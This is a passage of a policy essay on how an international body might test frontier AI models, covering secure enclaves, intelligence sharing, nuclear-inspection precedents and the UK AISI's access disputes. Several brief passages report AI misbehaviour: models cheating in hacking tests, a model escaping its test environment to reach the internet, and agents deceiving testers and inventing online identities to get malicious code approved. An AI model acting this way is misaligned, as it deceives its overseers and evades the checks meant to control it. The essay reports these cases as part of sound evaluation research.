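When the code is secret too, a party can black out parts of it, and software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that develops privacy software, tried the idea with AISI and Anthropic in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Most of that time went on steps done by people, while moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. But neither side put a real secret at risk, because Anthropic used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own,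 and AISI supplied five rows from a public biology dataset.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) presents this pilot as a sign that privacy technology has matured, which seems premature after a test on five rows of data. Its other case study may be more relevant to an intergovernmental body. OpenMined's software was also used to study social media recommendation algorithms with the Christchurch Call, an initiative of governments and technology companies against terrorist content online. The Call has no power to order a company to open its systems.

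The first tests with real secrets came in 2026, when Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave and two organisations tested it with unpublished questions. They were AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's national institute, whose questions concerned harmful content in a Singaporean context. Neither could see the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written for Google, reports that the company could not see the questions.

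Trask and colleagues give no scores, so the tests show that the procedure can work but not how safe the model is. They acknowledge that AVERI accepted the arrangement without being able to check everything, because some of Google's code was proprietary and rewriting it for inspection would have been too much work. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint, so a tester who suspected Google of cheating would still have had to rely on Google to confirm that the fingerprint was genuine.

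The model was small, more than a year old and already on sale. It ran on a single advanced chip, but the largest models need many. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model, so enclaves are not yet ready for pre-deployment testing of a frontier model. The Singapore test is still encouraging, because a national institute in a country with no leading developer tested an American company's model without either side revealing its secrets. However, Google wanted the test to succeed, and a less willing company might have been much harder to persuade.

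The US institute, CAISI, is also interested. Edwards reports that it began working with OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to test models while keeping data confidential, but no results are publicly known. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, has worked with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on "gray box" tests, in which the tester gets a partial view of a model's internal workings.

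An enclave would not remove every security objection. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, for example, would have barred foreign testers even if they could not see the weights.

### Agreed questions and open-ended searches

The plutonium device could check only what both sides had agreed on beforehand. This was enough because physicists already knew which isotopes and quantities mattered. AI testers often don't know in advance what they are looking for. Someone hunting for a universal jailbreak tries an approach, reads the reply and thinks of a better one. AISI, for example, learned how models solved Zero Energy by studying the models' attempts.

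A result that shows only pass or fail can also mislead. Models cheated in AISI's hacking tests, and an inspector who saw only a pass for each completed task would have counted the cheating as skill.

Enclaves are more flexible than the plutonium device because they don't need to hide a model's answers, whereas the full plutonium reading was itself secret. A company that sells access to a model expects its customers to read the answers, and AVERI's staff read them in the Gemini test. If the agreed program allowed it, a tester could hold a long conversation with a model inside an enclave and change her approach after each reply.

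Changing the program itself, for example to look at the model's internal activity in a new way, would be harder because both sides would have to review the new code. In the 2024 pilot, everything except the computing and file transfers took almost 27 minutes. At that rate, a search that needed 100 changes would take about 45 hours of joint calls, and a real company's lawyers would probably be slower. Trask and colleagues found in 2026 that legal agreements and code review had become the main bottleneck.

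The nuclear comparison fits best when a model's answers are dangerous. Suppose an international body wants to know whether a model can give accurate instructions for a nuclear weapon. Staff from most countries should not read the answers, so a program inside the enclave would have to grade them and report only a pass or a fail. The grading program would contain secret knowledge, so a nuclear-armed state would have to write it, and that state's rivals would want proof that the program had not been rigged.

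The open mode offers a partial solution. Open-weight models could serve the same purpose as the plutonium sources whose contents everyone knew. The members could run a less sensitive test on such a model in full view, repeat it in the enclave, and compare the results. Matching results would show that the equipment worked on familiar models, but a new model might behave quite differently. Langner and colleagues faced the same difficulty, because the plutonium they were allowed to show the inspectors might not resemble the secret plutonium.

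Trust in the hardware would be harder to establish. The makers of an enclave's chips can undermine its guarantees, and the chips in these pilots came from American companies. Singapore may be content to rely on them, but China would have good reason not to if the model being tested were also American. The Trilateral Initiative addressed this problem through joint design. Jointly designing advanced AI chips would be a huge task and would conflict with American export controls. The members might do better to build a small, simple device that checks the chips' work, and to start before they have a treaty.

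A body with rival members could then leave the open-ended searching to others. If a national institute with cleared staff found a jailbreak and the developer said it had fixed the problem, the international body could run the jailbreak against the released model in an enclave to confirm the fix, without its own staff learning the method. It could also check by fingerprint that the model on sale was the one the institute had tested. However, it would depend on national institutes for new tests, and a government that disliked the results could stop its institute from supplying more.

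## Work with defence and intelligence agencies

Some of the hardest tests a national institute runs depend on knowledge from other parts of its government. Nuclear laboratories know which details of a weapon matter, and intelligence agencies know what hostile hackers are trying to do. A classified partnership lets the institute use this knowledge and pass its findings to people who can act on them. But agencies that share secrets usually want a say in what the institute publishes.

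### What the agencies provide

The main American arrangement is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI's predecessor set up in November 2024 and chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Institutes of Health among the first members. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. They lend experts and equipment, and work together to develop tests and probe models for dangers ranging from nuclear weapons to attacks on power grids.

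TRAINS is valuable to a small centre like CAISI because it lets the centre borrow nuclear weapons designers it could hardly afford to employ. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It is hard to judge how much the taskforce has achieved, because the announcement mostly describes plans and little is publicly known about the results of its joint tests.

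More is known about how the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons, tests AI models for nuclear risks. Its specialists began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment in 2024. They then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear technology from a harmless one, such as a student's question about power stations. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025), Anthropic reports that it used the list to build a filter that sorted 96% of conversations correctly in early tests. Those tests used invented conversations, and real users are less predictable.

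Anthropic's engineers could use the list without learning how to build a bomb, because the weapons experts had put their secret knowledge into a less secret form. An international body could use a similar list if a nuclear-armed state supplied one, but it would have to trust that state not to have left out anything important.

The NNSA worked directly with Anthropic, so this success is weak evidence of the US institute's own performance. In October 2024, a presidential memorandum made the Department of Energy responsible for testing AI for nuclear risks and the NSA responsible for classified cyber testing. The idea that security agencies should do the most secret measurements therefore predates the second Trump administration.

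AISI's closest known partner is the NCSC, which helped with Zero Energy and issued the warning that followed. AISI also works with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025.

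These links help AISI's findings reach people who can use them. AISI could have published the Zero Energy results itself, but British companies already look to the NCSC for advice on when to update software. An international body could probably replace this part of the partnership quite easily, because national cyber agencies could read its reports and issue their own warnings.

But being part of a government doesn't guarantee influence. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the June 2026 shutdown, and that its evaluations had little effect on the decision. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the White House named the Commerce Department but not CAISI as a participant when it launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws.

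### The limits on the US centre

On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Hindustan Times carried his article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt was to last while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies the job of measuring how well models can hack. CAISI continued to test models internally.

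Ramkumar cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Some saw the halt as part of a struggle within the administration, in which Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. The White House did not confirm the instruction. Its spokeswoman said only that the administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

Members of both parties in Congress took the report seriously. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary why the government had blocked the reports. Both letters rely on press coverage, so they don't independently confirm the story. Transformer also reports the halt as fact, but the government has not published the instruction or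 explained which secrets it was meant to protect.

Within six weeks CAISI was publishing assessments again. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with hacking skills similar to those of an American model from February. The joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed six days later. The Associated Press was therefore exaggerating when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 24 November it released NIST's draft guidance on methods, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment.

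But both assessments it published in July were of Chinese models. In late 2024, its predecessor and AISI had published joint reports on two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Security concerns may explain the change. Attackers can test an open-weight model themselves, so a report on one reveals little new to them, while a report on an unreleased American model could reveal weaknesses that nobody else knows about. Publishing reports that put Chinese models behind the best American ones also suits the government. The public evidence doesn't show which reason mattered more.

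Even the reports on Chinese models may have become less complete. Khanna complains that CAISI no longer publishes its findings on propaganda and censorship in these models, although studying both was one of its tasks under the administration's own AI plan.

Security agencies may not be responsible for all the silence. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results then "languish[ed] internally". That was more than a year before the reported halt.

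The centre has also lost some of its independence. Its director resigned in July after three months, and his predecessor lasted four days. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Some think the arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear that political appointees will soften its findings.

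The new testing framework is even less open than the centre. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents about it, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. Tech Policy Press argues that this secrecy undermines public trust in the United States and abroad. Foreign governments are being asked to accept that American models are safe without being able to examine the test.

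AISI's experience suggests that an institute can work with intelligence agencies and still publish. It has close links to GCHQ, yet it published a detailed account of Zero Energy. The founders of an international body could write rules that let the body decide what to publish and let agencies that supply secrets remove only those secrets from a report.

### Why states share intelligence with international bodies

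Governments sometimes give secrets to international organisations. The American political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson explain why in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). A state that discovers a violation of international rules often wants to expose it, but publishing the evidence could identify a spy or show how much a satellite can see. If the state stays silent, the violation continues. If an organisation can keep secrets, the state can share the evidence with a few of its officials, who can study it and act on it without releasing it.

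Carnegie and Carson tested this argument on the IAEA, which improved its protection of intelligence in the early 1990s. They collected new data on intelligence that states had disclosed to the agency, and they analysed all known attempts by countries to get nuclear weapons. As they expected, states shared more after the change, and countries that now ran a higher risk of exposure had fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

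The timing makes the size of these effects uncertain. The Cold War had just ended, and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 had convinced many governments that the IAEA needed help. They might have shared more intelligence even if the agency had not changed how it protected secrets. Researchers also can't count disclosures that are still secret.

In a later book, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Carnegie and Carson extend the argument to war crimes trials, trade disputes and foreign investment. The economic cases are relevant to AI because the secrets often belong to companies. For instance, a developer might tell an international body about a rival's dangerous practice if the body could keep the source secret.

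Carnegie and Carson also warn that this kind of sharing gives well-informed states subtle influence. A state chooses which violations to report and is more likely to report an enemy's than its own or a friend's. An AI body that depended on American intelligence might learn a lot about Chinese laboratories and very little about American ones, even if everything it received was true.

### Satellite images of North Korea

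In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel, all in 1990. Inspectors then wiped equipment at the Yongbyon nuclear centre with cloth to collect traces of plutonium. One form of plutonium slowly turns into the element americium, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years, and had probably made more than it admitted.

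The United States gave the agency satellite images of two sites near Yongbyon that North Korea had not declared. They appeared to hold waste from the separation work, and somebody seemed to have tried to hide one under soil and trees. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium the country had really made, but North Korea refused to let the inspectors in, saying the sites were military.

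On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, demanded a special inspection. Later that month, his staff showed the American images to the board of member states in a closed meeting. The United States accepted that China, a rival with a seat on the board, would see this intelligence. The board backed Blix's demand on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accused the agency of relying on an enemy's intelligence.

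The images helped the IAEA persuade its board, but they did not get the inspectors into the two sites. The board found them persuasive largely because the agency already had evidence of its own. That evidence was not completely independent, since American laboratories had analysed some of the samples. But the inspectors had collected the samples in North Korea, so the board did not have to rely on the word of the United States alone.

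### American intelligence and UNSCOM

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) became much more closely involved with the governments that assisted it. The Security Council created it after the 1991 Gulf War to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid documents and equipment, so UNSCOM needed to know where to look. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane and a pilot to photograph Iraqi sites. Several governments also lent it staff and continued to pay their salaries. From the mid-1990s, UNSCOM listened to Iraqi radio communications to learn how the security forces moved material before inspections.

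These methods helped UNSCOM supervise the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and, in 1995, get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons.

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had also used UNSCOM's eavesdropping for its own purposes. Two months later Barton Gellman wrote in the Washington Post that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that transmitted pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. He said they had intercepted Iraqi military messages for years without telling UNSCOM. Much of the reporting relied on unnamed officials. The US government said it had helped UNSCOM on request, and denied using the commission to undermine the Iraqi government.

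The inspections had already ended when the reports appeared. UNSCOM's staff left Iraq on 16 December 1998, hours before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them return. But Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying, and many governments now thought that it had been right. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission. UN inspectors could not search for banned weapons in Iraq again until almost four years after UNSCOM's staff had left.

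An AI inspectorate could face the same accusation if it put monitoring equipment in data centres. If American engineers built a device that counted the chips in a Chinese data centre and sent the total to the inspectors, China would want to know what else the device was sending, and where. The inspectors might not know, just as UNSCOM apparently didn't know what else its equipment was sending.

### Using secrets without serving the supplier

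The United States gave intelligence to both the IAEA and UNSCOM but had far more control over UNSCOM's staff and equipment. UNSCOM's successor therefore employed its inspectors as UN staff, and Blix, who led it, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors. Governments may share less under this rule, because they like to learn whether their information was correct. An AI body could tell a government that supplied intelligence what it found, if it told the other members the same thing.

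An AI body would find it expensive to pay its own staff, and would be tempted to borrow testers from AISI or CAISI for a year at no cost. A few borrowed testers might do no harm, but they shouldn't be the only people who understand the equipment or see the raw results.

The body should also use intelligence to decide where to look, and base its conclusions on what it finds there. Under the rules of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, governments could give prosecutors confidential information as a lead. The prosecutors could not reveal it without permission and had to find other evidence to use in court. Similarly, if a state told an AI inspectorate that a company was secretly training a powerful model, the inspectors could visit the data centre and rely on its records and their own measurements.

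Relying on evidence that the body can show also makes the process fairer to the accused. In 2008 the IAEA was questioning Iran about documents, supplied by member states, on suspected weapons research. Some of those states had not allowed the agency to give Iran copies, and it had to ask them to reconsider. Iran said the documents were fake. Whether or not they were, Iran had reason to complain that it could not examine them properly.

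Other sources of information make a body less dependent on any one government. In 1993 few countries had satellites that could take detailed pictures of Yongbyon. The IAEA can now buy such images from companies, and similar images can show a large data centre under construction. Images can't show what a model in the data centre can do, so an AI body would still need access to the model or a tip from somebody who knew about it.

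These rules would not stop a suspected state from calling the inspectors spies. North Korea did so even though the agency had its own evidence. But the rules can give other governments good reason not to believe the accusation.

### Tests that need no secrets

A testing body could assess many AI risks without classified intelligence. For example, UK AISI and CAISI both have classified partnerships, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release, relied on tests that need no state secrets.

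One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model can turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target. The best models reached that stage for an average of 20 flaws.

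The other was AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

An international team with no security-cleared members could run tests like these. Intelligence would help it choose more realistic tests, because agencies know which weaknesses hostile states are using and how those states get past defences. Realism matters more when warning hospitals or power companies than when comparing models.

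Testers also do not need state secrets to study how AI models escape from test environments. Khanna's letter cites a researcher's report that Kimi K3 escaped from one in August and reached the open internet.

Testing models for biological risks needs more care. Testers want to measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it, and they can often replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that requires similar skills. The American draft guidance on uplift is public, so an international body could use or improve it. For chemical weapons, the body could ask the OPCW for help, since it already employs chemists from many countries.

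Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which testers need secret information. The countries that hold this information don't want it to spread, even if they disagree about other things. An international body could ask each country to test models separately and report only whether it found a problem.

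## Closeness to the leading companies

Britain is a useful partial test of how much closeness to developers matters. AISI, like its American counterpart, can rely on a state's secrecy arrangements, but most of the developers whose models it tests are American. It has cleared staff and a link with GCHQ, yet Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the institute test the model first. An intergovernmental body would be even further from the developers.

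### What closeness consists of

Closeness can mean that a company and its tester have the same government or nearby offices, that their staff trust one another, or that staff move between them. Each contributes to access in a different way, and an international body could obtain some more easily than others.

Companies seem to care about sharing a government with their testers. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in 2024, Sam Altman wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level" and that the US needed to continue to lead. But according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, Anthropic had already let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, while its co-founder Jack Clark was still looking forward to a first such test with the American institute. Nationality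 mattered more once the US government began to restrict who could use the most capable models.

Physical distance from the companies matters less. In May 2024, when it had just over 30 staff in London, AISI announced that it would open an office in San Francisco. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* says the office was meant to strengthen AISI's relationship with its American counterpart, bring it closer to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and help it recruit from the Bay Area. AISI had begun testing unreleased models from London months earlier, so it did not need the office to get access to them. Being nearby probably helps more with hiring and with informal conversations in which an engineer explains an odd result.

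Most of the unreleased models on which AISI has published results came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are based in the United States, even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, as AISI does. This is weak evidence about the value of proximity, since AISI may test Google's models without publishing anything. The comparison is also complicated by ownership, because Google DeepMind belongs to an American company, Alphabet. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, describes Britain as "not home to any major AI developers". British law applies to Google DeepMind's London offices, but Alphabet can decide to do the work elsewhere.

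AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, puts most weight on trust. He told a parliamentary committee that the institute's "trusted relationships" allowed it to test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry, according to Mint. A company that hands over an unfinished product risks having testers leak it or publish an embarrassing result too soon. An international body could earn a company's trust, but it would first need some access to show that it deserved more.

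Staff who have worked on both sides can speed this up. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist, and Paul Christiano, who led safety research at the American institute, had run a research team at OpenAI. They know how developers build and test their models, and whom to call when something goes wrong. Only the difficulties of recruitment would stop an international body from hiring people with the same experience.

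### The hold on British access

Until September 2026 AISI had been one of Anthropic's most favoured testers. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI and very few others had been able to examine Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic first left AISI out of pre-release testing with Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The article cites a Financial Times report that comparable American organisations had received the model and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

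Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. Anthropic had restricted access in a similar way before. When the government lifted the June export controls, the company restored Mythos 5 only to US-based organisations that the government had approved, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

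By contrast, a British government spokesperson said in early September that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its public release. De Zoete said the same in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. He acknowledged that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, but wrote that no organisation outside the United States had. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying that AISI was "in daily conversation with industry partners, including Anthropic".

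Andy Burnham, who was promoting AISI that week as a leader in international AI safety, met Donald Trump in New York on 22 September. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

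A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the US went first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of Astra. Perhaps American agencies had already finished with Astra when AISI received it, or the policy was newer or looser than the official suggested.

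On Sunday 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. The hold is usually said to have lasted 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but it may have been longer because nobody has said publicly when the White House made its request. Forty days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the reversal.

The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. Ministers had never admitted that the institute had lost access more widely, and Narayan spoke of working to "retain" it. He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although Politico's report had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the Telegraph included Google DeepMind among the developers whose unreleased models AISI could see again,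 so the original request may have been broader than Politico knew. Better evidence that access had returned came in November, when OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic ever supplied Mythos 5.1.

### Permission and persuasion

The hold suggests that foreign testers depend on permission from the developers' home government. AISI had more money than any comparable institute, three years of experience and daily contact with the companies, yet a request from Washington, without an order, was apparently enough to put its access in doubt.

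The main uncertainty is why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 back. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the decision to a White House request, but the launch came more than three weeks before anyone reported one. Anthropic could have decided by itself, perhaps to avoid a repeat of June. Even then, it would have been guessing what its government wanted, and AISI would have been just as dependent on Washington.

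The reversal is more encouraging. According to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, it followed lobbying by Narayan, who described weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, including at the UN and at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland. An ally that lobbies the US government and the developers may therefore regain access fairly quickly.

But the administration has not explained why it changed course. It had said from the start that partners would get the models after an American review, so some access might have returned without lobbying. Its general attitude may also have been changing. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) notes that Trump's new AI task force had said, two days before the Telegraph's story, that developers must report security incidents.

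Access has been interrupted once, which shows that it can be, but the fact that it was restored is poor evidence of how the next dispute would end. Narayan seems to agree. He was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Neither event is a sound basis for predicting what a body with both American and Chinese members would get. The Americans said their worry about Britain was timing, because they wanted to secure their own systems first. Their worry about China would remain after the review ended, because the United States does not see China as a partner with which to share its most capable models. Britain could also use its prime minister, its King and decades of intelligence cooperation to make its case. The head of an international secretariat would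 have none of these, although several member governments might lobby on the body's behalf.

That makes the prospects of such a body look worse than AISI's. However, no American law or treaty guaranteed what AISI was asking for. Before joining a body with rival members, the United States would have to agree on what the testers could see and who could read the results. The body might then have much narrower access than AISI but a stronger claim to it. The United States might also never agree. The events of autumn 2026 included no such negotiation.

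Britain's experience is a much better guide for a body made up only of American allies. Such a body could reasonably expect to test American models most of the time, often after the US government, and to lose access occasionally without explanation.

### Hiring people who can test frontier models

The best testers of frontier models could usually earn far more by building them. Developers often pay experienced researchers several hundred thousand dollars a year, much of it in shares. In 2025, AISI advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000, much of it an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. The British government loosened its pay rules to offer this allowance but still could not match the companies.

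Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower salaries. AISI can offer other things these people want, including early access to models, a large team of colleagues and the chance to brief a prime minister. The British civil service normally hires on merit through open competition, but the rules allow exceptions, such as temporary appointments and secondments. A new institute can use these to hire somebody quickly while the competition for a permanent post is still under way.

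The United Nations pays its professional staff on a common scale, with salaries set by grade and an allowance for the cost of living in each city. A mid-career specialist in Geneva or New York usually takes home well over $100,000 a year, free of national income tax. That compares well with the highest salary AISI advertised, after British tax. An international body would struggle to outbid Anthropic for staff, as AISI does, but UN pay need not be much of a disadvantage in competing with a national institute.

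The common scale is less flexible, though. A UN agency cannot easily pay a talented 27-year-old more than her grade allows, even if a company has offered her five times as much. Founders who wanted more freedom could set up their own scale, as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund did.

Geographical balance is a harder problem. The UN Charter puts competence and integrity first in hiring, but also calls for recruiting as widely across the world as possible. In practice, member states watch the numbers closely, and the UN Secretariat calculates how many of certain posts each country should hold. Suppose an AI body had 60 testers and divided the posts equally among 20 countries. It could hire only three Americans and three Britons, although a large share of the people who have tested an unreleased frontier model come from those two countries. The UN's actual formula gives more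 posts to large countries and large contributors, but the pressure would be similar. Hiring can also take many months, and good candidates may accept other offers in the meantime.

Recruiting worldwide has advantages too. Many excellent researchers could not work at AISI or CAISI because their nationality prevents them from getting a security clearance. A body that did not need clearances for most of its work could hire them. The founders could also require geographical balance across the staff as a whole but exempt a small testing team, if the member states would accept a team with several Americans and nobody from most other members.

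The greater difficulty is that recruitment and access depend on each other. Good testers want to work where they can test new models, and companies prefer to give new models to good testers. AISI overcame this problem early with the help of a government's money and reputation. An international body that opened without access would have trouble hiring the people who could persuade companies to grant it. Such a body might do better to build a reputation by testing open-weight models first.

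### Goodwill and capture

AISI relies on the goodwill of the developers it is supposed to examine for access to their unreleased models, and this gives them some influence over AISI. In November 2026, MPs on the business committee listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

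An overseer is "captured" when it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. This can happen without bribes or threats. A team that hopes to receive a company's next model has a reason to describe the current model's flaws gently, or to let the company decide when the results come out. Testers who expect to work for a developer one day have a reason to avoid antagonizing it. People who trained together and talk every day may come to see a problem in the same way.

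The clearest recent case of someone moving between government and a developer is Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He did not work at AISI, but he chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. Officials learned on 31 July that he planned to join Anthropic. According to McDonald (2026), the science minister, they agreed in August on safeguards that would let him hold both positions, including that he would take no part in decisions that might benefit the company.

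Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. Two days later, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) and described Clifford's new job as a global lobbying role. Clifford resigned from ARIA on 6 September but stayed until November while the government looked for a successor. Byrne asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy jobs and technology companies.

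This is evidence that there is an opportunity for capture in British AI policy, and that officials at first accepted more of it than MPs did. It doesn't show that anyone at AISI changed a finding. The appointment also brought AISI no visible benefit, since it became public the day after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without involving the institute.

MPs have also complained that AISI was slow to make time for them. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote to de Zoete on 7 September that his committee had asked in July for a meeting and heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting. The delay may mean that AISI, which talks to developers every day, gives Parliament too low a priority, or it may mean only that AISI was short of staff in a summer when AI agents were breaking out of their test environments.

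AISI's defenders can point to what it publishes, including reports of flaws in every system it tested. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken deceptive actions during its tests, and that one had invented online identities to get a human to approve malicious code, as The Indian Express reported. In late September, while the hold was in force, it published troubling results about GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulated attacks, which Constantin (2026) describes in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

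These findings make crude capture unlikely. A captured institute would probably not have published bad news about two of its most important partners, or done so again when its access was in danger. Anthropic probably did not withhold Mythos 5.1 in retaliation for the August disclosure, because it withheld the model from every organisation outside the United States, and OpenAI, which had received the same criticism, still gave AISI its next flagship model.

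Subtler influence is harder to rule out. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents of their own when AISI published its findings in August, so the findings were less awkward for them. A report that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also evidence to customers that it is powerful. AISI would risk more by saying publicly that a named company had ignored a warning or released a model too early, and it is not known to have done so. The institute generally avoids telling anyone what to do. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* notes that AISI was careful not to present the trends report as policy recommendations. That restraint suits the companies, though it may also be proper for a scientific institute.

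Irving, who has since left AISI, was blunter in October. According to Butcher's article, he told the Guardian that AI companies lacked the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. One remark by a former employee doesn't show that AISI's current staff hold back, but it would be worth knowing whether they feel as free to criticise a company by name.

An intergovernmental body that relied on voluntary access would face the same pressures, probably more of them at first, because it would have no friendly government to turn to when a company stopped cooperating. It could reduce some of them with ordinary staff rules. Former employees of developers told the business committee about contracts and financial arrangements that discourage people from speaking out. A testing body could therefore require recruits to sell their shares in developers and show that no old contract limits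 what they may report. It could also make staff wait before taking a job with a company they had tested. Each rule would make recruitment harder.

The IAEA and the OPCW limit how long many of their professional staff can serve, usually to about seven years. A similar limit at an AI testing body would stop officials from spending a whole career dealing with the same companies, but every tester would eventually need another employer, which would often be an AI developer.

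The committee proposes separating testing from enforcement. AISI would remain a centre of technical expertise, and a new regulator would have the power to demand proof of safety claims or stop a release. AISI's testers could then stay on good terms with the companies, because the regulator would be responsible for any punishment. The regulator would still depend on AISI's account of its findings, so the arrangement would work only if the testers had to pass on unwelcome results too.

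## Independence from any one government

When AISI and CAISI reported in July 2026 that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the best American models, Chinese officials had reason to doubt the finding, though it may well be correct. CAISI belongs to the United States, China's main rival in AI, and AISI belongs to Britain, a close American ally. American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese institute that declared a Chinese model safe. A body that belongs to no single state might be more widely believed, even if it did the tests less well.

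### Why states create bodies they do not fully control

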